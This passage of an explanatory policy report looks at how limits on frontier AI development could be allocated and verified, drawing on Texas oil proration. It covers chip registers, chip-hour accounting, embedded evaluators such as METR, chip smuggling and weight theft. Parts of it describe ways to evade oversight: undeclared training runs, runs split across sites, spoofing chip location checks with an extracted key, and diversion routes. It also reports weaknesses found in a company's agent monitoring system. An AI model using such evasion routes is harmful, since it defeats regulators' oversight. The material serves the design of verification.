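| Equally | Small companies | Rewards setting up extra companies |
| By auction | Whoever can pay, including rich newcomers | The largest companies might buy nearly everything |
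| A reserve for newcomers | New companies | Officials must decide who is really new |

Auctioning the quotas, with a limit on how much any one company could hold, looks like the best of these options. An auction would not reward companies for having been large before the rule, and it would give the public some of the quotas' value. In Texas, the owners of small tracts got that value for free. The limit on holdings would still need a good test of common ownership.

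Texas also had a simpler way to let newcomers in. Its 1932 law exempted new fields from market-demand limits until they produced more than 10,000 barrels a day. An AI regulator could exempt small amounts of computing, so that start-ups could begin without permission. The exemption would have to shrink over time, though, because if efficiency rose sixfold in a year, a fixed exemption would allow six times as much useful training.

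Giving every company the same quota would be less equal for AI than it was for oil. If methods improve sixfold a year, a newcomer whose methods are a year behind the leading company's could do only a sixth as much with the same number of operations. To give the newcomer an equal chance, the regulator would have to allow it more operations than the leader, and would have to assess each company's methods to decide how many more.

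## How could AI limits be checked, and where might they fail?

Federal officials could check most East Texas oil because it left the field through relatively few outlets. A limit on AI would be much easier to enforce if AI development also had to pass through a few places that officials could watch. The best candidate is the chip supply, since a company needs thousands of chips to train a frontier model.

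### Where is AI's pipeline?

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the amount one Nvidia H100 chip provides. Few companies make a significant share of it. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, projects that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026. But Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the American firm Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in one quarter of 2026, so a register of only Nvidia chips would miss a large amount of computing power.

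| Narrow point | How concentrated it is | What its records show | Which limit they could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | A few American designers dominate | Who bought which chips, and when | A limit on the chips a company owns |
| Data centre owners | Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 | How many chips were running, and for how long | A cap on training runs, if inspectors can tell what the chips were doing |
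| Cloud providers | Customers could rent about 9 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents | Who rented chips, how many and for how long | A cap on each customer's computing power |
| Electricity suppliers | Usually one or a few in each area | How much power each site used | A limit on the size of data centres |

The cloud estimate comes from a blog post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and covers chips sold between 2022 and 2025.

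By these figures, AI computing is about as concentrated as the outlets for East Texas oil were. But a record of chip sales shows how much computing a company could do, not what it did, and the company can use the same chip for years.

Monitoring electricity use has a similar weakness. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power. The 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would draw about 45 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. If better methods cut the number of chips to 900 within two years, the run would draw less than 1.3 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory.

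A register that began now would also miss the millions of chips already sold, though their share of the world's AI computing power would fall quickly if sales kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, chips sold after the register began would provide more than half of the world's AI computing power after nine months, and three quarters after 18. But a hidden training run on 32,000 chips would use less than 0.2 percent of those sold by the end of 2025, so the old stock could still supply many such runs.

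### Counting chips and explaining their hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check on each other's AI work. It assumes that a well-funded state is trying to cheat. A national regulator would have an easier job, because companies have fewer means to cheat than states do and the law could give inspectors a right of entry.

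| Check | What it shows | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location reports | Who has the chips, and roughly where | What the chips are doing | Sales and rough locations | Inspectors could count chips now, but remote reports need more secure chips |
| Cloud customer records | Who rented computing power, and how much | The real owner behind a customer, and companies that use their own chips | Customers' names and usage | Largely, because providers already keep records for billing |
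| Declarations of training runs | The size and date of each run a company admits to | Undeclared runs, unless inspectors can account for the remaining chip time | Training plans and perhaps methods | Companies could declare runs now, but proving the declarations complete is hard |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared equipment is there | Other sites, and most of what the software does | Building layouts and equipment | Yes, with a right of entry |
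| Embedded evaluators | How a company trains, tests and uses its models | Anything that staff or managers withhold | Potentially almost everything | Yes, but only where companies have let them in |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. TheChip supply chain is narrow, which makes tracking easier, while developers are getting better at linking many smaller sites, which can be harder to find. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to check that none leave.

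A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and replies to several servers narrow the area further. The chip proves its identity with a secret key. If someone extracted that key, another machine could answer in the chip's place, so this method needs chips that are much harder to tamper with.

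A regulator that knows where the chips are still needs to check whether they have trained a forbidden model. Inspectors could add up the chip-hours (one chip running for an hour) and ask the data centre's operator to account for them. For example, a data centre that runs 40,000 H100s continuously for 90 days uses 86.4 million chip-hours. Inspectors can rule out a hidden training run once the unexplained hours are too few to train a forbidden model.

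| Largest run allowed, in operations | Chip-hours that such a run needs | Share of hours that inspectors must explain |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 20% |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 92% |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 99% |

A low cap is therefore much harder to verify than a high one. The last row uses the cap in the draft treaty described earlier and assumes a single data centre. A developer could spread a run over several data centres, so inspectors would need to add up the unexplained hours at all of them.

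Checking what a chip did in a given hour is the difficult part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and see if they got the same results, but Scher and Thiergart point out that this would require a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a group that only answers text questions needs to send and receive very little. An inspector could therefore allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology, while most of the other methods they surveyed needed years of development.

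As in oil, the figures are more trustworthy when they come from separate companies. An AI developer and its cloud provider both need to know how many chip-hours were used for billing, just as an oil producer and a pipeline company both relied on the gauge. A developer that owns its data centres would supply both sets of figures itself. Even a separate provider may have an interest in the developer's success. Amazon, for instance, is a large cloud provider and a major investor in Anthropic.

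None of these checks would do much to enforce a waiting period. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty, explains that verifying whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than verifying whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. A model uses chips in much the same way when it writes code for a customer as when it writes code for its own successor. To tell the difference, someone has to see what the company is asking the model to do.

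### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic began giving outsiders this kind of access in 2026. The company said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. It said it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

The METR team has six people, who use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings, but it can make METR remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

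The first large result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much difference that power can make. METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to this work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

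METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders would have struggled to see this. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had hardly sped up apart from one jump, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable.

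Yet METR also disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That is a legitimate worry for a company that wants to slow the race, but withholding the material could also help Anthropic compete with its rivals. Readers can't tell how well the missing evidence supported the conclusion.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it split its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this. A regulator enforcing the AI Futures Project's cap on research computing would need to know that split, so the test of embedded evaluators most relevant to pacing has not happened yet.

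*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. METR's own disclosures support some of this. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

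METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) said that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The November review, which appeared after Gyges wrote, weakens the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to disagree with it. The charge that METR has no power still holds, because neither finding obliged Anthropic to act.

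A law could give evaluators that power. It could also require companies to show a regulator the evidence they kept from the public, as Texas refiners had to open their books. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should obtain METR's full report. But a company's secrets are easier to steal when more people see them. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a digital key for using public models. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but a group with access to several frontier companies would be an attractive target for spies.

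How useful evaluators are also depends on how much access they have. METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this. Three weeks was enough to find these faults, but checking whether a company keeps to a limit all year would require longer access.

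### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so there is some evidence on how well controls on AI hardware work. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI computing power there. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates this figure in two ways. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as missing or diverted. The researchers reduce this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raise it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. This method gives a median of 530,000.

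For the second route, the researchers multiply the probable number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then add an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers. This gives 700,000 chips. Each route depends on a quantity that nobody has measured well, but the two use largely different evidence and their ranges overlap, so together they are more credible than either would be alone.

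Two earlier estimates were lower. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, later extended that work to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because it assumed smugglers were moving newer and more powerful chips.

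Trade records provide another check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Texas investigators similarly compared the gasoline leaving refineries with the oil those refineries could lawfully have bought.

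The comparison also works for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to news reporting that Epoch AI cites. The gap doesn't prove that the rest went to China, but a register that showed such a gap would give officials a reason to investigate.

Other chips reach Chinese-linked users through sales that look ordinary. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of Nvidia's Californian customers had Chinese owners. Some such companies have leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). C4ADS (2026), which studies illicit trade, found Chinese universities and research institutes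 among the likely direct buyers of restricted chips. A register that recorded only the first buyer's name and address would miss much of this.

The chip seller may have little reason to look harder for diverted chips. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reported that in November 2026, 15 specialists in national security and AI policy sent the Justice Department a letter asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept supplying customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips, or had "deliberately blinded itself". The letter does not establish that Nvidia did either, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The government has not looked very hard for diverted chips. CNAS (2025) reported that the agency responsible for export controls had less money for enforcement, after inflation, even though its duties had grown.

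Officials have been tightening the rules as they find gaps. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the Justice Department had brought five cases that described transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods, and that the Commerce Department had said it would require licences to ship advanced chips to five more countries. Texas and Washington tightened their rules on hot oil in much the same way.

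Smuggling may not even be the largest leak. Foreign companies can lawfully rent chips or buy permitted models:

| Source of computing power | Estimate | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Illegal under American law |
| Bought by China from foreign suppliers | Over 460,000 H100-equivalents | Legal when sold |
| H200 chips that the US could license for China under a 2026 rule | Up to 1 million chips | Legal with a licence |
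| Available to rent worldwide | About 9 million H100-equivalents | Generally legal, even for Chinese customers using data centres outside China |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the figure for legal purchases, and *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the think tank IFP, gives the one for future licences. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the licences alone could exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025. The last row is an upper limit, because it covers all customers and nobody knows how much of it Chinese companies use.

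An American developer could also get around a domestic limit by renting computing power from a foreign cloud provider. But the five largest owners of AI computing power are American, and the US government could require them to report their customers, including those using machines abroad. It would have less power over a foreign provider that already had its chips.

### Leaks that no meter would show

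Producers had to ship hot oil to buyers to profit from it, so checking shipments could make it hard to sell. But a developer can benefit from a frontier model without releasing it, by using it to speed up research on the next one.

Running the model still takes chips and electricity, so a company that used thousands of copies for research would have many chip-hours to explain. Compute accounting can't show what each copy was doing, but it can reveal unexplained hours for evaluators to investigate. Whistleblowers could also help, because a secret is hard to keep when hundreds of employees know it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers to be effective for many kinds of rules.

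Small experiments are much harder to detect than large training runs. A team looking for a better training method may need only a few hundred chips, and what it finds might later improve a much larger run. A regulator could lower the size at which companies must register their computing, but it would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses. Checks on compute are therefore better at limiting the final training run than the research that leads to it.

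Secret copying of an AI model is harder to detect than oil theft was. When an operator stole oil through a hidden pipe, less remained in the tank or the reservoir, and measurements could eventually show the loss. A trained model is a set of numbers in computer files, which someone can copy without changing the originals, so comparing what came in with what went out does not work. The best defence is to stop the files from leaving. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining strong security with close monitoring of the data centre, which would also make it possible to watch how every copy of the model was used.

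Developers of open-weight models give the files away and can't recall them, so a limit has to take effect before release. A foreign developer outside the regulator's reach could still release a model that Americans could download. President Eisenhower could limit oil imports in 1959 because the oil came by ship or pipeline, but customs officers can't inspect downloads the same way. The government could ban American companies from using foreign models and enforce the ban against large firms, but it would have little hope of stopping individuals.

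### Foreign developers as imported oil

Harm from foreign models is a bigger problem for domestic limits than the loss of customers to foreign developers. Imported oil took sales from Texas but did not damage its reservoirs. A dangerous foreign model could harm Americans even if no American bought it. Domestic limits might therefore make American companies lose their lead without removing the danger.

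The United States has one advantage that Texas lacked, because Chinese AI developers still want American-designed chips, whereas foreign oil producers needed nothing from Texas. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that, since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

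The best open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese, and they are only some months behind the strongest models American companies have released. The real gap is probably larger, because the leading American companies keep better models to themselves. Even so, China has stayed much closer than one would expect with a seventh of the computing power, perhaps by using chips more efficiently, renting them abroad and learning from American models.

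Amodei wants to slow American companies, keep export controls and seek cooperation with China on safety. According to Mowshowitz, he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and he supports three bills on chip controls. Amodei also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

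Sceptics doubt that America's lead would last. They argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the most powerful AI will eventually belong to an authoritarian government, which may take less care over safety.

How serious this objection is depends on the size of the lead and how much each side slows down. As a rough guide,

months until the rival catches up = lead in months ÷ (rival's speed − American speed)

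where a speed of 1 means the normal rate of progress. Suppose the lead is six months and a law cuts American progress to half its normal rate. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 12 months. If export controls reduce its speed to three quarters, it takes 24 months. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores how much Chinese developers learn from American models. If they learn a lot, slowing the leader also slows the followers, and the lead lasts longer.

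By this arithmetic, Amodei's plan could work if companies need only another year or two to make AI safe. Lifland doubts that this would be enough time. The AI Futures Project expects a safe transition to take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. To make a six-month lead last eight years while developing AI at half speed, the United States would have to hold China to about 56 percent of its normal speed. Export controls that leak hundreds of thousands of chips are unlikely to slow China that much, so Lifland concludes that China would probably have to agree to slow down too.

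If talks failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing, and try to slow China by other means. Both plans would then rely on measures such as export controls. The plans differ mainly in whether to give up some of the lead to seek an agreement first. Neither side can show how many years of safety work remain.

An international agreement would also need much stronger checks than a domestic law. An American regulator could fine a company or inspect its buildings, but neither government could do that to the other without permission, and each would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, because inspectors could visit data centres before the more advanced technology is ready. But both governments would have to admit them,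 and the sites each most wanted to inspect would probably include those the other most wanted to keep secret.
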